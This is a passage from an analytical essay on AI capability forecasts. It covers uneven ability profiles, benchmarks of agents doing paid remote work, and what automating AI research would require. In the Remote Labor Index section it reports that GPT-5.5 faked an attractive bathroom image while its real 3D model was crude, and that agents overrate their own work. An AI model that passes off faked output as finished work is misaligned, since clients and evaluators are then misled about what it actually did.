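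They calculate the index only as an illustration, for the two Gemini models and the two tests in the table. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 on the puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scores 2.29 and 0.47, which gives 0.91. So the newer model scores higher and more evenly, at least on these two tests.

The fall is partly real, because the puzzle score rose by about 1.5 standard deviations and the mathematics score by only 0.3. But the mathematics score had little room to rise, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had already answered 13.2 of the 15 contest questions correctly and a perfect paper scores only 2.5 standard deviations. A model with full marks on both tests would have an index of about 0.47, even if its abilities differed greatly beyond what the tests can measure. The index also depends on which people the models are compared with, and the mathematics baseline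 consists of contest entrants. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Against such a sample, both models would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, which would make the index 2.0 for the older model and 1.3 for the newer one.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, built a much larger system called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". It describes the questions first, then the models. They wrote rubrics for 18 dimensions. Eleven are mental abilities, such as logical reasoning and modelling other people's minds, and five are kinds of knowledge. The last two are how unusual a question is and how long it would take a person. Each question gets a level on every dimension, from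 0 (no demand) to 5 or more (very high demand). For example, a question about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved without her knowledge may be at level 4 for modelling minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample. Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 models. To find a model's ability on a dimension, they took the questions rated no higher on any other dimension and plotted the model's success rate against the level of demand on that dimension. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Unlike an ECI score, this number doesn't change when someone adds another model to the comparison.

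On the knowledge dimensions, the levels follow school stages, with high school at 3, undergraduate study at 4 and graduate study at 5. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it had a little more than an undergraduate's knowledge of the subject. A school stage makes sense as a label for a single ability like this one, but not for all 18 together.

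Of the 15 models, Babbage-002, a small older model from OpenAI, answered 10% of the questions correctly and was very low in every ability. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, answered 84% correctly and was among the strongest. The models between these extremes had different strengths. Larger models had more knowledge, whereas models that reason step by step before answering did better at logic and mathematics, even when they were small. A small reasoning model can therefore be ahead of a large ordinary one in logic but behind it in knowledge, so neither is at a higher stage overall.

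ADeLe also shows how a profile of abilities can reveal a likely failure that an average would hide. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four dimensions, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because of the second dimension, although its average ability is well above the average demand. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict from the demand levels whether a model would answer correctly. Given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the program gave the first a higher chance of success 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to 81% for kinds of task it wasn't trained on, and to 75% for new benchmarks. A research job differs from an exam much more than one benchmark differs from another, so predicting research performance from exam results should be less reliable still.

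It is harder to tell from ADeLe whether a model's profile is even, because level 4 in one dimension may be rarer among people than level 4 in another. Romero and colleagues tried to fix this by tying each level to the share of the world's population that could answer a question at that level. The original rule of thumb was that each level up cuts the number of people who succeed by a factor of 10. They estimate that the factor is actually about 5 for knowledge, 17 for attention and 32 for the length of the task, while for comprehension the level hardly affects how many people succeed. After this correction, models rank higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities.

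These factors are rough. Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to extrapolate from the groups that had taken each test. When they checked the method on groups with known results, it worked very well on one set of reasoning tests but only moderately well on international school tests. ADeLe's questions are also text only. Few test social or spatial reasoning, and none requires learning a job over several weeks.

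### Why the profiles are uneven

Researchers noticed the pattern long before language models. Morris and colleagues trace it to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that machines need much less computation for high-level reasoning than for perception. Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, writes in *The Shape of AI* that he and his co-authors invented the term "jagged frontier" in 2023. The term describes AI's ability to do some work very well and other work very badly, in ways that don't match human intuitions about difficulty.

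The usual explanation is that different things come easily to models and to people, because evolution shaped human minds for tasks that mattered to our ancestors, while models run on different hardware and learn in different ways. But Coey (2026) points out in *On Jaggedness* that recognising faces, producing language and guessing what others think all mattered to our ancestors, and AI has steadily caught up on all of them. He sees no reason why scientific judgement should be an exception.

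Other explanations point to decisions that AI companies make. Morris and colleagues suggest that more or different training data might smooth a model's profile, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on attempts that a computer can mark right or wrong, might make it more jagged by pushing the model towards specific goals. They test neither suggestion. Krakauer adds that companies train models for the benchmarks they know about, which nobody could do with Spearman's subjects. If companies' decisions are the main cause, weak spots should disappear when companies work on them. Mollick thinks this happened with mathematics, which improved rapidly after it became an obvious barrier.

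ADeLe's results only loosely fit the part about rewards. The reasoning models gained most clearly in logic and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. But they also improved at picking out relevant information and at modelling people's minds, so the training seems to have helped with more than it rewarded. The evidence on modelling minds comes from only about 300 questions.

A deeper explanation is that models don't learn the way children do. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. Melanie Mitchell develops this point in The Yale Review, writing that children have bodies, are curious, constantly intervene in the world to see what happens, and care about the results, while a language model learns by predicting text that someone else has written. She also quotes Ilya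 Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental.

LeCun and Browning's claim doesn't apply directly to current models, which also learn from images and from practising tasks. The Gemini tests also count against the strong form of the claim, that understanding what one sees requires a body. The table gives the results of Galatzer-Levy and colleagues for two models released two years apart.

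| Test | Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 96.7% | 99.5% |
| Reversing a list of digits | 55.6% | 100% |
| Algebra in words | 61.5% | 97.4% |
| Algebra in pictures | 28.2% | 97.4% |
| Completing a visual pattern | 35.6% | 80.0% |
| Spotting what is missing from a picture | 55.1% | 79.6% |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that more scale and better training alone may not overcome "fundamental architectural limitations" in how models handle images. Their results only partly support this. Their main evidence was a gap between algebra in words and algebra in pictures, which had closed by the last model. Models improved more slowly at spotting a missing detail, which may need the kind of everyday knowledge of objects that Mitchell has in mind. Sutskever's complaint is harder to test this way. If a company has to train each ability separately, scores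 will rise on whatever it trains, and the weakness will show only on tasks that nobody thought to include.

### If models pass people quickly enough

The best defence of a single scale is that models' abilities are uneven but that this won't matter for long. This argument came up in replies to a post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*. The post describes asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and getting 401, although the model could write code and speak dozens of languages. It argues that people and AI don't belong on one scale, because one can't imagine a human with such a profile. One commenter gave the same task to OpenAI's o3 and reported that it wrote exactly 269 words.

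Another commenter agreed that a single line describes current models badly, but expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years. On a graph of the whole history of intelligence, five years would be narrower than the plotted line. Mollick attributes to the writer Tomas Pueyo the similar view that human ability is more or less fixed while AI's is growing fast, so AI can stay relatively bad at something and still become better at it than any person.

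This is a good reply to the post, and the two Gemini models show how it could work. The older one was better than people at contest mathematics but worse at the puzzles. Its successor was better than people at both, although it was still much better at mathematics than at the puzzles. A single scale can work again once a model's weakest ability is above the human level, even if its abilities are still uneven.

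The reply holds only if the weakest abilities keep rising, and it isn't clear that all of them do. Mollick describes an attempt to map AI's abilities in which reading, mathematics and reasoning improved rapidly while memory hardly improved. But he thinks companies may fix such a weakness suddenly once it holds everything else back, so a lack of progress so far is weak evidence about the future. The exceptions to "almost everything" could also be important. A forecaster of AI research can ignore them if they are ordering pizza and folding laundry, but not if they include learning from a failed experiment, because one missing ability can hold up a whole job.

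Timing is a bigger problem for Aschenbrenner. Models may pass people at different abilities in different years. A single line gives one year for all of them, so it can be wrong by as much as the gap between the first crossing and the last. An error of five years would matter to Aschenbrenner, whose second jump takes only four years, from 2023 to 2027, though it would hardly matter to someone asking whether AI will overtake people this century. If the crossings are spread over nearly five years, a model could be ahead of people at some abilities and behind at others for the entire jump, and the line would be least informative over the period he uses it to forecast.

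A slow crossing wouldn't necessarily make his conclusion too optimistic. Coey argues that by the time a very jagged AI's weakest ability reaches the human level, its average ability will be far above that level. The first model that could do everything a researcher does would then be superhuman at most of the job, unlike a new PhD. People who wait for the last weakness to disappear before taking AI seriously would do so very late.

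Models' scores across different abilities have clearly risen, but whether they have become more even depends on how one measures the gaps. Coey thinks the gap between AI's best and worst performance is growing, though he gives no measurements. In the Gemini tests, it seems to have shrunk. Across all nine tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored between 28% and 97%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 80% and 100%. But scores can't exceed 100%, so the best ones had almost no room to rise while the worst ones caught up.

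Whether the gap between vocabulary and spotting missing details in pictures shrank or grew depends on the measure. It halved in percentage points, from 42 to 20, but grew in odds, which the ECI uses. The older model's odds of a right answer were 24 times as high on vocabulary as on the pictures, and the newer model's were 47 times as high. Even that increase depends on a single question, because the newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, made one mistake in 184 vocabulary questions, and a second would have brought the 47 down to 23. Tests this easy can't settle the matter. That would take tests that the best models still often fail, with human results for comparison, covering the abilities where models are strongest and weakest.

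## From expert answers to a drop-in remote worker

Premise 5 requires that a model be able to hold down an ordinary computer job before it can automate AI research. In 2024, this was a prediction about systems that didn't exist. AI companies have since built many parts of such systems, and researchers have tried them on real paid work.

### What "drop-in" requires

*Situational Awareness* describes the drop-in remote worker as an agent that a company can onboard like a new hire and leave to do weeks of work on its own. A chatbot only answers and waits for the next question. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are closer to a remote worker, since they plan, edit files, run programs and fix what breaks. But a developer usually chooses the task and checks the result. Code is also unusually easy for an agent to work on, because nearly everything in a codebase is text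 and automatic tests quickly show whether a change works.

A firm can also redesign its work around a model. An insurer might rewrite its claim forms so that a model can process the routine ones, and keep its staff for the rest. Aschenbrenner calls this effort "schlep", and thinks models short of a drop-in worker will need a lot of it. A drop-in worker would need much less, because it fits into the job as it stands. He therefore thinks economic value might jump quite suddenly when such workers arrive, since many firms would still be adapting to the weaker models.

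"Drop-in" is the demanding part of the phrase, because existing jobs were designed for people. Job descriptions leave out what any competent adult does unasked, such as remembering what the team decided a few days ago or asking about an instruction that makes no sense. If an AI system can't do one of these things, a colleague has to do it instead, so the firm has to redesign its work, which a drop-in worker shouldn't require. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied a similar standard in October 2025. Willison's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* quotes him as saying to think of an agent as "almost like an employee or an intern", and that the agents of the time couldn't do such a person's work.

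Aschenbrenner named three things that would turn a chatbot into this kind of worker: a way to onboard it, longer thinking, and the ability to use a computer.

### Onboarding

He proposed to make up for GPT-4's lack of workplace information with a longer *context*, the amount of text a model can process at once. GPT-3 could process about 2,000 tokens and GPT-4 about 32,000. By 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could process over a million. Google's researchers gave Gemini a dictionary and a grammar of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, and it learned to translate English into Kalamang about as well as a person learning from the same materials. Such a model could presumably also learn from a company's documents and old messages.

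AI companies did roughly what he suggested, and their models now use long contexts much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, includes a test in which the model must find the right one of several similar items in a very long conversation. In conversations of half a million to a million tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 73.8%.

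Aschenbrenner assumes a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, so a million tokens is 167 hours of thought, or about a working month. He thinks a new hire becomes quite useful after about that long, but the company's documents have to fit into the same million tokens. Agents have usually replaced a full context with a summary, and OpenAI admits that each summary can leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves. GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes and search its earlier contexts. Anthropic reports that keeping files while playing the card game *Slay the Spire* improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8.

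### Learning on the job

The main objection to Aschenbrenner's account is that chatbots lack some of the abilities a worker needs, and no amount of unhobbling will release abilities they don't have. Patel (2025) makes this case about learning in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, had probably spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy his transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten, which he found impressive, but they never got better at these tasks.

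When Patel wrote an essay with a model, its first few paragraphs were bad. He rewrote them and told it what he had done, and its next suggestions were good, but when the session ended it lost everything it had learned about his taste. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at her first mistake and writing instructions for the next, who has to play Charlie Parker from those instructions. He thinks people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements with practice, and less because of their raw intelligence.

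One of his complaints, that Claude Code would often undo an improvement he and the model had worked out together, has turned out to be about a hobble. This happened because the summary left out the reason for the improvement. Better notes can fix this, and GPT-6 Astra's searchable record is an attempt to do so.

Know-how that nobody has written down is harder to give a model. A long context can hold every document a company has, but an experienced video editor's feel for what an audience likes isn't in any of them. Patel's editors acquired it by noticing many small things themselves. Aschenbrenner also saw this gap, and writes in a footnote that people turn what they read into lasting skill by practising, but that there was no equivalent way to move what a model learns in context into its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The gap matters less in bookkeeping than in video editing,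 because most of what a bookkeeper needs to know about a firm would probably fit into notes.

In *Situational Awareness*, the hope was that a few extra skills would be enough. AI companies have instead trained their models in advance on many skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that AGI isn't imminent if they won't. But an AI company can use one course of training for millions of copies of a model, so training in advance can be worth its cost even if models will learn on the job in a few years. Patel's argument is stronger for knowledge specific to one firm, which nobody outside the firm can put into the training.

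In June 2025, Patel gave a 50% chance that by 2032 AI could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. In the December essay, he expected companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. Models that improve by using their own notes arguably fit the 2026 prediction.

He also estimated that if progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that models could transform the economy without learning on the job, because firms would build around what the models can do rather than give up when the models didn't fit "existing human-shaped holes". Mowshowitz makes a good argument about economic value but gives up on the drop-in worker, which by definition would fit those holes.

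### Thinking for longer

Aschenbrenner thought GPT-4 could reason for only a few hundred tokens before it became incoherent or got stuck. He converted tokens into working time by assuming he thinks at 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week.

| Tokens of reasoning | Working time for a person | OOMs above GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | 0 |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 1 |
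| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 2 |
| Hundreds of thousands | A working week | 3 |
| Millions | Several months | 4 |

He expected enormous gains from moving down this table, because a smart person can do far more in a few months than in a few minutes. He estimated the gains from a 2021 experiment with the board game Hex, in which 1.2 OOMs of extra computation during play made up for one OOM less in training. If the same held for language models, four OOMs of extra thinking would match about three OOMs of extra training, or roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

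This prediction came closest to being right. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, and other developers soon released similar models.

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* shows that, two and a half years after Aschenbrenner's essay, models work two to three rows further down his table than where he put GPT-4. The test consists of 122 long professional tasks that a program can mark, such as laying out a circuit board or finding the fault in a payment system. In one run, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon produced 10.2 million tokens, an average of about 84,000 per task, which is 14 hours of thought at Aschenbrenner's rate. GPT-6 Astra averaged the equivalent of seven hours and Claude Opus 5.5 about 29. METR's time horizon for software tasks has similarly reached about a working week.

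But a model can use more tokens without completing more tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 used two and a half times as many tokens as Kimi 3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, and completed the same share of the tasks, 43.4%.

### Using a computer

Aschenbrenner called computer use perhaps the most straightforward of the three steps toward a remote worker. He compared ChatGPT to a person in a sealed box whom you could only text, and expected that models able to handle images would soon operate a computer as people do. Agents now do this by taking a screenshot, clicking or typing, and taking another screenshot.

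Patel doubted that it would be easy. An agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, so each training attempt is expensive, and nobody has recordings of computer use on the scale of the text on the internet. He was too pessimistic about short tasks. OSWorld is a set of some 360 tasks on a Linux desktop, and people complete about 72% of a corrected version, according to gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8*. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best system at 90.2% in August 2026. Epoch AI cautions that a near-perfect score means only that a model can carry out simple, realistic tasks in that kind of environment.

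Longer tasks are still hard for agents. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes a successor with 108 workflows across desktop programs and 31 imitation websites. About 70% of the workflows take a person more than an hour. The best model on its leaderboard in early December 2026, Claude Opus 5, finished 44.3%. Agents do badly when they have to keep track of something that isn't on the screen. They repeat earlier work, miss updates or follow a plan that no longer applies.

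Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, told Patel in 2025 that they expected reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026. Such an agent would do someone's taxes by finding the receipts, chasing missing invoices by email, asking about doubtful expenses and filing the form. Patel gave even odds for 2028. With less than a month left in 2026, the agents on the OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard fail at more than half of its workflows and are a long way from being trusted with a tax return, although the leaderboard doesn't include some of the newest models.

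### Tests on paid work

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to testing whether an AI agent can do a remote worker's whole job. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the company Scale AI collected projects that freelancers had already been paid to do, together with the client's brief, the input files and the finished work. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from the freelance site Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. They took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. Three trained evaluators compare an agent's work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

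When Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The top score rose sixfold in less than a year, and more capable models have come out since. In one project, the client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but up close it had crude, rounded prongs that a jeweller's client wouldn't accept.

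Models score much higher on GDPval, a test from OpenAI. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the American economy, according to Epoch AI. The tasks call for documents, spreadsheets and presentations, and an expert in the field compares the model's version with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In the first results, from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the human expert on nearly half the tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*. GPT-5.4 reached 83% in March 2026, according to Argus Report. GPT-5.5, the next model in the series, completed 6.3% of the freelance projects.

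### Why good answers don't add up to finished projects

Part of the difference is that language models are best with text and tables, while many of the freelance projects call for 3D models, video or sound. Another reason is that GDPval gives a model one attempt at an assignment that an expert has already defined, so the model never has to find out what the client wants.

A project can also fail when most of its steps are right. OSWorld 2.0 checks each workflow at an average of about 27 points, and Claude Opus 5 earned 77.7% of the available credit but finished only 44.3% of the workflows. It must have earned about 60% of the credit on the ones it didn't finish. An employer who receives a set of accounts that is 60% right still has to find the errors. Gemini 4 Carbon had a similar gap on Agents' Last Exam, where it scored 77.4% with partial credit but completed 45.9% of the tasks.

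A well-known calculation suggests that even a small error rate makes long projects unlikely to succeed. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the project, its chance of finishing *n* steps is *pⁿ*. An agent that is right 99% of the time has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of finishing 100 steps, and about an 8% chance of finishing 250, which is roughly the average length of an OSWorld 2.0 workflow. To finish 44% of 250-step projects, it would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

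People make mistakes at more than one step in a hundred and still finish long projects, because they notice most of their mistakes and fix them. Let *e* be the chance of an error at each step and *r* the share of errors that the agent repairs. The chance of finishing becomes

(1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ.

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps, it finishes a 100-step task 61% of the time when it repairs half its errors, and 90% when it repairs nine in ten. Learning to notice errors can therefore raise the completion rate as much as learning to make fewer.

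In its July tests, the Remote Labor Index added a second agent to review the first one's work, because agents tended to overrate their own. The second agent inspected each product as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. The results improved, but this process can fix only the errors that the critic notices, and AI systems miss many of them. The Remote Labor Index also built an automated judge and tuned it to agree with human evaluators on older models' work. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%, so people rejected at least 65% of the work that the judge accepted. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. Spotting this requires opening the 3D file in the right program,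 and agents are still weak at that kind of computer use.

In the formula, *r* is high for errors that cause a crash or fail a test, and low for errors that only an experienced person would notice. This would help explain why agents do so well at programming. Unreliability is therefore partly a hobble, which a second agent and a bigger budget can relieve, and partly an inability to recognise good work.

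If accumulating errors were the main obstacle, agents should fail more often at longer projects. They do on OSWorld 2.0, but on the Remote Labor Index a model's success rate is flat or rises slightly with the time the freelancer took. The kind of work seems to matter more than how long it takes. Human hours are a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs, because current models can finish in minutes some work that takes a person hours, but can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

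All these tests leave out much of what a drop-in worker would have to do. The Remote Labor Index excludes any project that involves dealing directly with the client. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both the index and GDPval are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores wouldn't mean AI could take over a whole profession. A low score is more informative, because an agent that fails at five out of six projects with a clear brief can't yet replace the freelancer who also had to work out the brief.

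### Larger models or better use of them

Aschenbrenner was largely right about longer thinking, and right about computer use for short tasks. So far, what he called onboarding has given models good notes, but they still don't learn a job the way an employee does. The drop-in remote worker hasn't arrived, though his forecast runs to the end of 2027.

Nobody outside the AI companies can say exactly how much of the progress came from larger models, but a few comparisons help. Snorkel AI lists two sets of OSWorld 2.0 results for Claude Opus 5 at different levels of effort. Between the lowest and highest levels, the share of workflows it finished rose from 19% to 31% in one set and from 22% to 44% in the other. Those gains came entirely from letting the same model think longer. But Opus 4.8 finished only 20.6% at its highest level, about as many as Opus 5 finished at its lowest, so training had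 also improved something, whether or not the newer model was larger.

A better model can also score lower if it puts less effort into each task. On Artificial Analysis's (2026) own version of GDPval, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol, which means it would lose about 56% of direct comparisons. It took 24 turns per task, while the older model took 45.

The freelance projects offer some evidence that larger models do better. Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many as Opus 4.8 with the same surrounding software. Fable 5 costs more per token, which suggests it is larger, but it also had three times the budget for each project. It is even harder to separate the causes of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%, because the models, surrounding software and budgets all changed together.

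Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction. Aschenbrenner counted it as unhobbling and guessed that a small amount might be enough. Patel describes a supply chain of companies that, by late 2025, was building practice environments for models, and OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra had "targeted training for professional environments". Training on that scale probably teaches new skills as well as unlocking existing ones. It also uses a lot of computation, so one could count it as growth in effective compute, but Aschenbrenner didn't include it in the base-model growth he was adding up.

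None of his three ingredients comes from a larger base model alone. A GPT-4 with 100,000 times the effective compute that still had to answer without working through the problem first, and could only exchange text, would still be only a chatbot, though a brilliant one. Better base models surely helped, though Aschenbrenner thought they might not need to be much better than GPT-4. But most of the progress towards a remote worker seems to have come from unhobbling and from training in particular kinds of work, so the size of the jump in effective compute did not decide the outcome. We also can't use OOM counts to predict when the missing abilities will arrive. Learning on the job might require only a new method and the compute companies already have, or models might still lack it after another five OOMs.

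## What automating an AI researcher would take

An agent that makes a crude engagement ring might still be good at AI research, because that work is almost entirely text, code and numbers. Aschenbrenner thinks this makes AI research one of the easier jobs to automate. But people use phrases like "automated AI researcher" for systems that leave very different amounts of work to humans, and some are much closer to being built than others.

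### Five targets

The table orders five definitions from weakest to strongest. They come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), *Situational Awareness*, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out which model abilities would call for stronger safeguards. The current version of the policy is from 2026, and Anthropic (2026) describes the 2025 version in its record of changes.

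| Target | What the AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | Well-defined tasks, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days | Choose the tasks and direct the work |
| Anthropic's entry-level threshold (2025) | All the work of a junior AI researcher | Senior research |
| OpenAI's AI researcher | Research that advances AI | Supervise |
| Aschenbrenner's AGI | The whole job of an AI researcher or engineer | Nothing in that job |
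| Anthropic's current threshold | The jobs of all its research scientists and engineers, at a competitive cost | No research or engineering |

OpenAI says it had an AI research intern by September 2026, and it wants an AI researcher by March 2028. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the intern as agents that take on bounded pieces of work after people decide what needs doing. OpenAI doesn't define supervision, which could mean approving every experiment or reading a summary once a month, so it is harder to say how much more the AI researcher would do.

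Aschenbrenner's definition covers one job and sets no limit on cost. Anthropic's covers everyone from its newest engineer to its best scientist, and requires the models' cost to be within a factor of five of a competitive cost. A system that did a researcher's job for a hundred times the salary would meet Aschenbrenner's definition, but no company would run many copies of it, and his account of what happens next assumes perhaps 100 million copies.

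Anthropic would also consider its threshold met if AI progress accelerated dramatically, probably because of automation, even if people still did some of the research. The company would have to see or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI. If computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that rate, two years' progress would happen in one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic points out that this isn't the same as making researchers twice as productive, because doubling what goes into research doesn't necessarily double the progress. The company clarified this in April 2026 because an earlier wording could have meant either.

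This test doesn't fit the table's order because it concerns the pace of progress rather than what a model can do. A company could pass it without having a model that could replace a single researcher.

### Is research an easy target?

Aschenbrenner argues in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the second chapter of his essay, that automating AI research doesn't require solving robotics first, because researchers can do their whole job on a computer. He also calls the job "fairly straightforward, in the grand scheme of things", and describes it as reading the literature, coming up with questions or ideas, running experiments to test them, interpreting the results and starting again.

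He adds that some of the biggest breakthroughs of the last decade were very simple. One was the residual connection, which makes a layer of a neural network output *f*(*x*) + *x* instead of *f*(*x*), where *x* is its input. Another, he says, came from fixing a bug in earlier work on how large a model should be for a given amount of computation.

These examples show that a breakthrough can be hard to find even when it is easy to write down. Adding *x* takes a couple of characters, but so do countless other changes, nearly all of them useless. Still, simple ideas often take little compute to test. Researchers trained the first Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, on eight chips in a few days. A system with mediocre judgement could find some ideas like this by trying a great many, as long as small tests are enough to identify the good ones.

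Kannegieter replied that even the tasks Aschenbrenner calls straightforward need context, common sense and abstract reasoning, which he thought language models lacked. His evidence about the models is out of date. But he also argued that most expertise isn't written down, which is probably as true of research as of video editing.

AI researchers often say the hard part of their job is choosing what to study. Jason Wei, in *Practicing AI research*, calls choosing ideas well "a huge multiplier on research impact" and says good execution can't make up for a narrow topic. He finds designing experiments "typically straightforward", so he agrees with Aschenbrenner about that half of the job. The researchers interviewed for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* also distinguished planning a direction from planning an experiment. They made different predictions about how much of the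 work AI would automate and how soon, but all focused on software engineering.

An anecdote in *Situational Awareness* fits this view better than Aschenbrenner's own. An intern at a leading AI company told him about spending months suggesting experiments, which a senior researcher said were unnecessary because the results were predictable. Aschenbrenner finds this encouraging because he thinks a model could read every paper, study every experiment its company had run, and practise predicting the results of millions more. But the intern could presumably have carried out all of the suggested experiments, and still lacked the senior researcher's sense of which ones weren't worth running.

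### One project in six phases

A list of the tasks involved in AI research makes it easier to see which ones AI can do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes one, modelled on the O\*NET database that economists use to study American jobs task by task. O\*NET is too vague here. Its closest entry to an AI researcher starts with "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost any desk work. Epoch AI lists over sixty narrower tasks and groups them into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

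In a hypothetical project, a team suspects that it could train its models with less computation by filtering out passages they can already predict.

The team has to decide whether this project is worth three months of work and a share of the company's chips, when they could instead be trying to improve models' memory. No program can check that decision when they make it. Even after finishing the project, they won't know how the alternative would have gone.

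Next they *design* the experiment. They choose small models to train with and without the filter, and they have to tune the ordinary method as carefully as the new one. Otherwise the filter may look better only because they set up the ordinary method badly. An experienced colleague would probably notice an unfair comparison, but an automatic check would catch only crude mistakes.

To *build* the filter, someone writes the code and prepares the text. Automatic tests are most useful at this stage, but a filter that also throws out all the poetry could still pass them.

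When researchers *run* the training, software can report a crash, an idle chip or a sudden rise in loss. Epoch AI's tasks for this phase include watching for such problems and getting the run working normally again.

Suppose the filtered models reach the same loss with 5% less computation. The team then has to *analyse* that result. They can check whether the saving was luck by repeating the runs with different random starting points. It is harder to tell, without an expensive run, whether the saving would hold in a model a thousand times as large. The filter might also have made the models worse at something that hardly affects the loss.

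Finally they *communicate* the result, so the company can decide whether to use the filter in its next big model. A program can check the figures in their report against the logs, but not whether the report will give managers the right degree of confidence.

Epoch AI also rates how far current AI automates each task. A 0 means the AI adds nothing, a 3 means it does large chunks of the task under close direction, a 4 means it does most of the task under supervision, and a 5 means it needs little or no human involvement. Aschenbrenner's word *fully* implies a 5 on every task that matters. OpenAI's intern could meet its definition even if it scored only 3s and 4s on building and running, and 0 on deciding.

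The ratings are subjective, as Epoch AI says, and AI systems might not need to do some of the tasks, such as writing memos, because they may have better ways to share findings. But the list lets readers ask which parts of the job a better benchmark score covers.

### The part that stays slow

Suppose the filtering project takes 100 days: 10 for choosing the problem and judging what the results mean for the company, 50 for the rest of the human work, and 40 for waiting for models to train. If AI did the rest of the human work instantly, the project would still take 50 days, so it would be only twice as fast.

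In general, if a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times as fast, the project takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k* of its original time. The whole therefore speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. The table gives the overall speed-up for different shares.

| Share of the work automated | Automated part 10 times as fast | Automated part instant |
|---|---|---|
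| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Automating 90% of the work perfectly gives at most a tenfold gain, and automating 99% at most a hundredfold gain. *Weak point in most important century full automation* makes a similar argument about science and technology generally, that automating "almost everything" could have a far smaller effect than automating everything.

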